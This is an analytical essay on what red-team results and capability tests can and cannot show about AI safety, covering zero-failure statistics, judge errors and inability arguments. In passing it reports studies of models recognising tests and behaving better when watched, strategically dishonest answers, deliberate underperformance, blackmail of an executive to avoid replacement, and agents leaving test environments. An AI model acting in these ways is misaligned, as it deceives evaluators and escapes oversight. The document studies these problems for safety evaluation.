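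Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer who starts with no information about a system can conclude from a period without failures. If the failure rate is constant but unknown, then after t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

When t equals t<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half. Somebody who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing must therefore first watch it run that long without failing. By the same reasoning, 520 harmless outputs give roughly even odds that the next 520 will also be harmless. A model that receives a million similar prompts a day would receive 520 in about 45 seconds.

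An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with stronger beliefs, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs. In one example, an observer tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

Testing can still support more modest claims. Bishop writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can show that the rate of unsafe failures is below some bound, though in practice the bound is not low enough for systems such as avionics.

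Test results from before a repair don't count as trials of the repaired model. Suppose a red team tries 520 prompts, one succeeds, and the developer changes the model to block it. The other 519 results came from the old version, so rerunning the successful prompt provides only one trial of the new version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that gaining confidence in the repair seems to require another long period of testing without failures.

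### How far a null result should change the odds

An upper bound does not tell a reviewer how much to change an existing opinion of the model. For this, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is for an unsafe model and for an acceptable one. In most of Kaur's calculations, the unsafe model has a harm rate p and the acceptable model has half that rate, because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction in harm. The likelihood ratio of a null result is then

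[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]<sup>n</sup>

For 520 prompts and a p of 0.1%, this is 0.77. A reviewer who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe would then put the probability at about 44%. The table shows how many independent prompts, all with harmless outputs, would reduce the odds further.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | To halve the odds | To reduce them tenfold | To reduce them a hundredfold |
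|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

These numbers are larger than one might expect from the rule of three because the acceptable model also produces some harm. The 299 prompts needed to reject a harm rate of 1% reduce the odds of that rate twentyfold if the alternative is a model that is never harmful, but only by a factor of about 4.5 if the alternative has a rate of 0.5%.

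How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the odds that the model is unsafe must fall to 1:100 before release. If the odds start out even, the evidence must reduce them a hundredfold, as in the last column.

Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. At that limit, a null result cannot even halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the unsafe model's harm rate is below about 0.0014%. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The limit is a judgement, and a hundred times as many prompts would lower the boundary a hundredfold, but it would be hard to write 10 million truly independent prompts.

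### One failure against a clean run

Kaur finds that whether one harmful output outweighs many harmless ones depends on the harm rates. The table applies Kaur's formulas to a test of 520 prompts, again comparing an unsafe model with an acceptable one that has half its harm rate. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the tested model is the unsafe one, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is the acceptable one.

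| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Likelihood ratio of no harmful outputs | Likelihood ratio of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.27% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.13% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At a harm rate of about 0.13%, one harmful output and a clean run are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, since one multiplies the odds by 1.41 and the other divides them by 1.41. One harmful output is stronger evidence if the harm is rarer than that, and a clean run is stronger if it is more common. The rate at which they are equally strong is roughly 0.69/n, so it falls as the test size n grows.

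Kaur concludes that a clean run can outweigh a failure. If the unsafe model's rate of harmful outputs is 1%, Kaur calculates that a clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harmful output. But at that rate, both results favour the acceptable model. In 520 prompts, the unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and the acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful output is fewer than we would expect from either. The two results favour different models only if the unsafe model's rate is below about 0.27%.

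The comparison is also valid only if the requirement allows some harmful outputs. If it forbids even one, a single confirmed harmful output means the model fails, no matter how many harmless outputs it produces.

### Why the attack success rate is not enough

Red teams often do much more than run a fixed list of prompts. Kaur extends the analysis to any procedure, using the probability q<sub>1</sub> that it finds harm in an unsafe model and the probability q<sub>0</sub> that it finds harm in an acceptable one. If the procedure finds no harm, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is (1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>).

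Suppose two red teams each test 100 unsafe and 100 acceptable models, and each finds harm in 90 of the unsafe ones. The careful team also reports harm in 10 of the acceptable models, while the indiscriminate team reports it in 85, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses.

| | Careful team | Indiscriminate team |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models with a null result | 10 | 10 |
| Acceptable models with a null result | 90 | 15 |
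| Share of null results that come from unsafe models | 10% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of one null result | 1/9 | 2/3 |
| Likelihood ratio of five independent null results | 1/59,049 | about 1/8 |

One null result from the careful team is stronger evidence than five from the indiscriminate team. A passive benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 harmless outputs to provide as much evidence. If a team found harm in 90% of both kinds of model, its null results would not help distinguish them. A report that gives only the 90% attack success rate on unsafe models hides these differences.

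These percentages illustrate the formula and do not come from real red teams. Kaur's paper also exaggerates when it states that one campaign by the careful team and five by the indiscriminate team differ by two orders of magnitude in evidence, since its own table gives them similar values. On Kaur's logarithmic scale, one careful campaign provides about five times as much evidence as one indiscriminate campaign.

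### What counts as one trial

An expert attacker reads each answer before choosing the next prompt, so Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If the careful team sends 100 prompts in one campaign and treats them as 100 independent trials, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/9, it will claim near certainty from one trial.

To get a second trial, testers have to repeat the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Even then, the campaigns may not be independent. Suppose the 10% of unsafe models that the first team misses all have a flaw that neither team knows how to look for. The second team will then miss them too, and its null result will add no evidence to the first.

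Testers can estimate q<sub>1</sub> by applying the procedure to a positive control, a model they already know to be unsafe in the relevant way, and recording how often they find the harm. Without a positive control, nobody can tell whether a null result reflects a safe model or a weak search. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report the success rate against them.

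A few positive controls are not enough to establish a high success rate. Suppose a team finds the harm in nine out of ten control models. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the team's success rate is above about 61%. If q<sub>0</sub> is 10%, a null result on a new model could then have a likelihood ratio as weak as 0.44, compared with 0.11 if the true success rate were 90%.

The control models also have to resemble the model under test. A developer might make a control by removing a model's safeguards, but a team that can break an unprotected model may still fail against one whose safeguards have less obvious flaws. The team's success rate on the controls would then be too high an estimate for the model under test.

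Estimating q<sub>0</sub> is harder still, because it requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit where no estimate is available. That gives a cautious value for the evidence, but leaves little evidence if the limit is close to q<sub>1</sub>.

### Related prompts and assumed harm rates

Prompts in a benchmark are often variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so ten related prompts provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ measures how closely the outcomes for prompts from the same template agree, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (complete agreement).

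With families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper bound after a null result then rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%, or to roughly 1.9% with families of 25. These figures are rough, and Kaur recommends modeling the dependence statistically for formal reports.

The same problem arises when testers sample several answers to one prompt. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total, and the model gave a harmful response to four of the prompts. The card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can calculate a 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for the share of responses that are harmful. The share of responses would be more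 useful because users receive individual responses.

Such gaps appear to be common. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact total. None of the documents reported how strongly the outcomes depended on one another.

The harm rates in Kaur's calculations are also assumptions, taken from the few published estimates. Kaur is confident that existing public benchmarks are large enough for harm rates near 1% and too small for rates near 0.01%, but puts less weight on the exact percentages. The rate also depends on the oracle. An oracle that flags borderline answers will produce a higher rate for the same model, which makes the behaviour easier to detect but changes what the test measures.

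### Prompts unlike those in real use

Even a very large number of harmless outputs supports a claim only about prompts like those tested. Suppose one kind of request always produces harm, and it makes up one in 100,000 of the prompts that testers draw from but one in 100 of the prompts that real attackers send. A test of 520 prompts will produce no harmful outputs 99.5% of the time, although attackers succeed with 1% of their prompts. The certificates by Chaudhary and colleagues likewise cover only the distribution of prompts that their user defines.

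Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This confirms that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but they are meant to represent attacks. Checking whether they resemble real attacks would require a large collection of those attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

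A model may also learn to refuse familiar wordings of a request without learning to avoid the harm. Published attacks have succeeded by putting a refused request in a different form. Kaur therefore recommends that testers report, alongside the main result, results on reworded prompts and on kinds of attack kept out of the original test. Independent bodies could keep some test prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them.

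### Attackers who come later

A null result also reflects the skills and tools the red team had at the time. Any complex system can fail suddenly after a long record of success. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. AI safeguards face the further difficulty that attackers search for weaknesses and share what they find.

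The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of these tests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

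Two months later, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique broke safeguards that had resisted earlier methods. A developer who had relied on an earlier null result would have had to test again, even though the model had not changed.

AI models are also becoming better attackers. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) that the institute had built. If a red team used weaker models, its null result is poor evidence about attackers with access to these models.

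### Reporting the effort instead of a verdict

The 40-fold figure suggests that testers could report an unsuccessful attack better by stating how much time or money they spent on it, instead of calling the safeguard unbroken. Another group can then judge whether a real attacker could spend more.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It compares four models tested under identical conditions. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. The testers did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those two is unknown, but it is higher than what the testers spent. A pass-or-fail result would not have shown how little it cost to break Grok and Gemini.

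The effort needed to find a jailbreak is easier to interpret than a pass-or-fail verdict, but it can also mislead. If finding a jailbreak takes ten minutes, a 40-fold improvement raises this to less than seven hours, which is still within reach of a determined attacker. Attackers can also divide the work. If 100 people search independently, they put in a total of 40 hours of effort in 24 minutes.

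Littlewood and Strigini's formula roughly estimates how long a safeguard will last. If a red team has failed for 40 hours, and the chance of success per hour is constant but unknown, the safeguard has a 50% chance of withstanding another 40 hours of similar attacks. This estimate is probably optimistic, since real attackers learn from their failures and acquire better tools.

### Models that recognise a test

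An unsuccessful red-team attempt is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves better in tests than in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which was which. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest.

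The researchers asked the model directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. The limit is valid only if the model answers honestly. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts, since the public examples of real use may differ from any company's actual traffic.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts by reading a model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

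A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its performance in opposite directions, so models that misjudge the purpose of a test may look less safe than they are.

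Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A tester who used only the version with the line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

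This kind of behaviour breaks the arithmetic of zero failures, because one decision by the model can determine every outcome in the test. Suppose an unsafe model has a probability s of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. Otherwise, it produces harm at rate p. The probability of a null result is then

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first remains. If s is 10%, at least 10% of such models will pass, however many prompts the test has. A null result can then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of ten, even if acceptable models never fail.

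Kaur notes that if the control model is worse at recognising tests than the model under examination, the success rate measured on the positive control will be too high, and the null result will be weaker evidence than the formula implies. A model might even underperform on purpose, which is a particular concern in capability tests.

Testers can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do, but a model has no record of real use before its release. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. Some evaluators may decide that the results support no conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the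 evaluation.

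## What does a successful red-team attack show?

A successful attack shows that a model can produce a particular harmful output, if the output is really harmful and the test worked as intended. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red-teaming a type of "existence proof". Whether the output also violates a safety requirement depends on what the requirement forbids.

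### Three kinds of requirement

| Requirement | What one genuine harmful output shows | What else the tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The model never does this | The model violates the requirement | Nothing |
| The model does this at a rate of at most p | Possibly very little | The limit p, the number of attempts and how the testers chose them |
| No serious harm results in deployment | The model could contribute to harm | Whether someone could obtain the output in the deployed product and use it |

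Suppose testers draw 520 prompts at random from real use, and one of them produces a harmful output. If the requirement allows a rate of 1%, this is no evidence of a violation, since a model at that limit would produce about five harmful outputs on average. If the limit is one in a million, the result is strong evidence of a violation, because a model that meets the limit would produce any harmful output in at most about 0.05% of such tests.

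This arithmetic does not apply if the testers searched for a prompt that works. Readers often cannot see that search in a published attack success rate, because many studies count a harmful request as a success if any one of many attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one response as a success. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. Kaur therefore treats a harm rate as a property of the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling method together.

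A successful attack on a model may not cause harm in deployment, where filters, account checks or human approval may stop the harmful output. A product can also cause harm through the way its parts interact, even if a test of the model alone finds nothing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises red teams for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the systems around them.

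### Mistakes by the judge

The oracle in a red-team test is usually a program, called a judge, that checks each response to determine whether the attack succeeded. Early judges often just searched for refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a successful attack.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how misleading this was. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the responses were vacuous or incoherent. They then paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models to a range of jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the responses by 0.48 on average. Their own judge, which gives refusals zero and scores other responses on how specific and convincing they are, overrated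 them by only 0.01.

An attack's measured success rate still depends on the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a 96.0% success rate for one type of attack when they scored responses by keyword matching, and 2.7% when they used a judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 730 responses that people had labelled. The harder of the two datasets contains 330 responses. None are refusals, and 73 are successful jailbreaks. The published rates imply that one widely used judge, from JailbreakBench, flagged 85 of the 330 as jailbreaks, 30 of them wrongly. The best judge, JADES, wrongly flagged about 10.

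Even a judge with few false alarms can produce mostly false reports if real failures are rare. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated judge checked against 600 hand-labelled jailbreak attempts flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The table shows what a judge with these error rates would report for 1,000 responses.

| Harmful responses | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Reported rate | Share of flags that are false |
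|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 23 | 3% | 75% |
| 89 | 68 | 21 | 9% | 24% |
| 500 | 382 | 12 | 39% | 3% |

This judge would report a true rate of 1% as 3%, but would understate a true rate of 50%. Repeated attempts also make a false flag more likely. If a model gives 100 harmless responses to the same request and the judge's errors are independent, the judge has a 90% chance of flagging at least one.

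A judge's error rates on one set of responses may not hold on another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge on 859 labelled responses. The judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the hazardous ones. At those rates it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but in the full benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreak prompts.

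*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did little better than chance at assessing attacked models' responses, measured against 6,642 human labels. The researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, so the result applies to difficult cases rather than to all responses. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

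Judges can also miss most real failures. According to *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), small judge models under-reported jailbreak success more than twentyfold because they classified compliant responses as evasive. An audit that rechecks only the reported failures would miss this error.

### Outputs that sound harmful but don't work

A judge may correctly decide that a model complied with a request even though the answer is useless. Checking bomb-making instructions takes an expert, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers instead. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics or biology questions, broke these safeguards with eight jailbreaks, and compared the answers with those of the unrestricted models. The drop in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the jailbreak.

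Models can also give wrong answers for strategic reasons. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes advanced models that respond to harmful requests with dangerous-sounding text whose subtle errors make it harmless in practice. A red team that cannot check the content would record such a response as a successful attack.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. They advise against relying on this performance loss for protection in safety cases.

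### Broken tasks and tools

Tests of agents can go wrong in more ways, because the result also depends on simulated websites, files and tools. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, but the checking program wrongly rejected the result. In another seven the task itself was broken. One task, for example, was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Together these errors account for 15.3% of the failures. The benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, so the share may differ for safety tests.

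Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked whether 34 simulated tools in four benchmarks worked as described. They confirmed seven defective tools and one grader fault. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data did not match their descriptions. Its car rental tool, for example, confirms a booking's end time but never stores it. A tester who looked only at the stored booking could blame the agent for the missing time.

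The grader fault is in MedAgentBench, which simulates medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the software reports success but leaves the record unchanged, and the grader treats that report as evidence. If an agent ordered a dangerous dose in this environment, the test would show that the agent had sent the order, which would violate a rule against ever sending such an order. The test would not show that a working hospital system would have accepted it.

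Published results often lack the information needed to sort out such cases. *ShellBench* (2026) reports 84,600 attempts by agents at everyday tasks, of which 14,430 failed at least one safety criterion. Readers cannot tell from the published totals whether the agent, the software connecting it to its tools or the infrastructure caused a given failure.

### Tests stricter than the requirement

A judge can apply its rule correctly and still report a response as a violation when the requirement permits it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that other researchers had written as examples of what AI companies prohibit. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of political activities, attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had reportedly succeeded more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one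 of the ten requests in that category, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

The rule Maple and colleagues apply can produce the same mismatch. For most types of harm, a response counts as a violation if it gives practical help or treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. A response that endorses a crime without explaining how to commit it therefore fails the test, even though it doesn't violate a requirement never to give practical help.

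Systems can also fail Huang and Peleska's exhaustive suites because of permitted deviations, but the reference model defines exactly what the tester expected. Red teams need to state their rule for failure just as clearly in their reports, or readers cannot tell which requirement a failure concerns.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Researchers disagree most about harmful behaviour in scenarios that might never arise in real use. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

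In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research on scheming, in which AI systems are said to secretly pursue their own goals. They argued that researchers who tried to teach apes language in the 1970s relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into the animals and lacked a clear theory to test, and they warned that research on AI scheming risked repeating these mistakes. On this view, a striking transcript is weak evidence of a hidden motive, because the model may simply be continuing the story that the prompt sets up.

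Lynch and colleagues had conceded part of this in their paper. They had deliberately left the models few options besides failure and harm, and had placed the crucial facts close together, which may have suggested to the models that they were supposed to use them. They knew of no such behaviour in real deployments, but argued that developers should find these failures before companies give agents more access and less supervision.

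They also offered evidence that the artificial setting might hide misbehaviour rather than cause it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. But this was not a controlled comparison, because the model determined which group each run belonged to. Whatever led it to call a scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely. Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations suggests the opposite.

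How much an artificial scenario exaggerates risk can only be judged case by case. ToolEmu, for example, uses a language model to imitate an agent's tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), its creators found that 68.8% of the failures it identified were valid real-world risks. The other failures cannot be assumed harmless, but they are weaker evidence about deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests remain informative about deployment only if their designers account for the possibility that systems understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

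Much of the dispute depends on what the model is required to do. If a developer claims that a model never attempts blackmail, an attempt at the fictional company refutes the claim, whatever the model's motive. The experiment does not establish how often blackmail would occur in real offices, because its scenario is not a sample of real office situations. Some failures can be identified without such interpretation or a judge's score. In 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had left their test environments and reached other systems.

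### Checking a reported failure

Suppose an office agent sends a confidential file to an outside address in one of 400 test runs. Five checks can establish what this failure means.

To reproduce the failure, the testers should save the model version, settings, prompts and tool outputs, then repeat the run in a clean environment. If the true rate is one in 400, another 400 runs will miss the failure 37% of the time, so failing to reproduce it does not prove that the agent can't do it. If the testers do reproduce it, Kaur's likelihood ratio for "the agent can do this" against "it cannot" is 1 divided by the chance of a false report, or 100 if that chance is 1%.

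**Someone who doesn't know the original verdict should rescore the output**, with expert help if its usefulness matters. A second automated judge may repeat the original mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right about only 17% of the responses that all the other judges had misclassified. Reviewers should also record their reasons. Nine people who labelled responses for Maple and colleagues agreed well on whether a response was unsafe (0.88 on a reliability scale), but less on whether it gave practical help (0.63) or made the harm seem acceptable (0.54).

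**The analysis should find the first departure from intended behaviour.** Dong and colleagues classify each failed run by the earliest mistake that made it fail, rather than the most visible one. *ATBench* (2026) separates the earliest source of the risk from the agent's own unsafe behaviour. If the address book in the office example returned the wrong address, the tool introduced the risk, although the agent may also have broken a rule by not checking the address. A tester with a reference model can look up the expected output at every step, but without one, people have to decide what the agent should have done.

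*OSGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes it easier to match a successful attack to a requirement. It checks specific conditions, such as whether protected content stayed private and unrelated files survived. When a run fails a safety check, the evaluator reports which condition the agent violated. If the file in the example was a public brochure wrongly marked confidential, the agent may have ignored a label without disclosing a secret.

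**Estimate its rate.** The testers need new runs for this, because the search that found the failure was designed to find failures. They also have to correct for the judge's errors:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*, a reported rate of 5% becomes (5 − 2.3) / (76.4 − 2.3), or about 3.6%.

That gives the rate within the test scenario. To estimate the rate in deployment, the testers multiply it by the share of real tasks in which the situation arises and by the probability that the other safeguards fail. If the situation arises in one of every 100,000 tasks, the agent sends the file in one of 400 such cases, and the safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts, the company can expect one leak per 400 million tasks, or about one every 40 days at ten million tasks a day. The share of real tasks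 is often the hardest number to obtain before release, and an error in it changes the estimate by the same factor.

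## Why can capability tests rule a danger out but not confirm it?

Besides searching for harmful outputs, developers try to show that a model is incapable of doing something dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. It does not rely on refusals or filters, so it still holds if an attacker gets past them.

Testers can rarely have a model attempt the dangerous task itself, such as shutting down a power grid, because the attempt could cause real harm. They use proxy tasks instead, which are safe to run and easy to score. Ideally, a proxy is easier than the dangerous task and a necessary part of it. A model that can't do such a proxy can't do the dangerous task either, but one that can may still fail at the rest of the task.

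Suppose a burglar tries to pick the lock on a front door to reach a safe. If the burglar can't pick it, the money is secure, provided no window is open and the burglar wasn't just pretending to struggle. If the burglar can pick it, the safe may or may not hold.

With an ideal proxy, the test works like an exhaustive suite, which every system that violates the requirement fails. The requirement here is that the model cannot do the dangerous task. Evaluators set a threshold score on the proxies and clear a model that scores below it. This verdict rests on assumptions similar to those for state machines.

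| | Suite for a state machine | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test cover every violation? | The system has at most m states. | Nobody can use the model for the dangerous task unless the model can do the proxy. |
| Does the system behave in the test as it would in use? | It is deterministic and resets completely. | The model shows its full ability. |
| What else can explain a failure? | a harmless departure from the reference model | an ability that is not enough for the dangerous task |

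Engineers can support the assumptions in the middle column by analysing source code. Whether a proxy is necessary depends on the attackers as well as the model. For example, an attacker who buys a secret software flaw does not need a model that can find one.

### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out such an argument in full. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one.

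Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks from novel ones. Testers can list conventional attacks and check whether the model can help with them. They can't design a proxy task for an attack nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer promises to monitor the model after release and take it offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model.

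For conventional attacks, the developer chooses risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with several weeks and up to $1,000 to spend. This person uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The danger is that the model makes the attacker as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

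The proxies are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests the ability to find vulnerabilities and the other the ability to exploit them. Evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges without the model. They then test the model in several set-ups. Volunteers might work with it through a chat window, or it might run as an agent with occasional hints from an evaluator.

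Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the discovery challenges and apprentices solve 40%. The evaluators set the threshold at 30% to leave a margin. If the model's best score is 18%, they clear it for this risk model, provided the proxies are adequate and they have brought out its full ability. If a later model scores 55%, they can't clear it. But that score doesn't prove that a data analyst could use the model to break into a power company, where the flaws may be harder to find and defenders may notice the attempt.

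Goemans and colleagues write that the proxies are adequate if falling short on either set implies that the risk is not a concern. That implication holds only if the attacker needs the model's help with both steps. An attacker who starts from a published vulnerability needs no help with discovery, so it would be safer to clear the model only if it falls short on both sets.

They also accept proxies that strongly predict the dangerous ability but aren't necessary for it. A low score on such a proxy is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but not proof. If 5% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones score below the threshold, a low score has a likelihood ratio of 1/14 for danger. With a necessary proxy, the ratio would be zero.

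The template lists other defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to pick challenges that the model does badly on. Volunteers may try less hard than real attackers, which would make the human baselines unreliable. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete.

Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" risk models, because a model that can't enable basic attacks is unlikely to enable sophisticated ones. This relies on a model's abilities developing in roughly the same order as people's, but a model can be better at tasks that people find hard than at tasks they find easy.

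### When the tests no longer clear a model

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. An inconclusive test is therefore a reason to apply the stronger protections.

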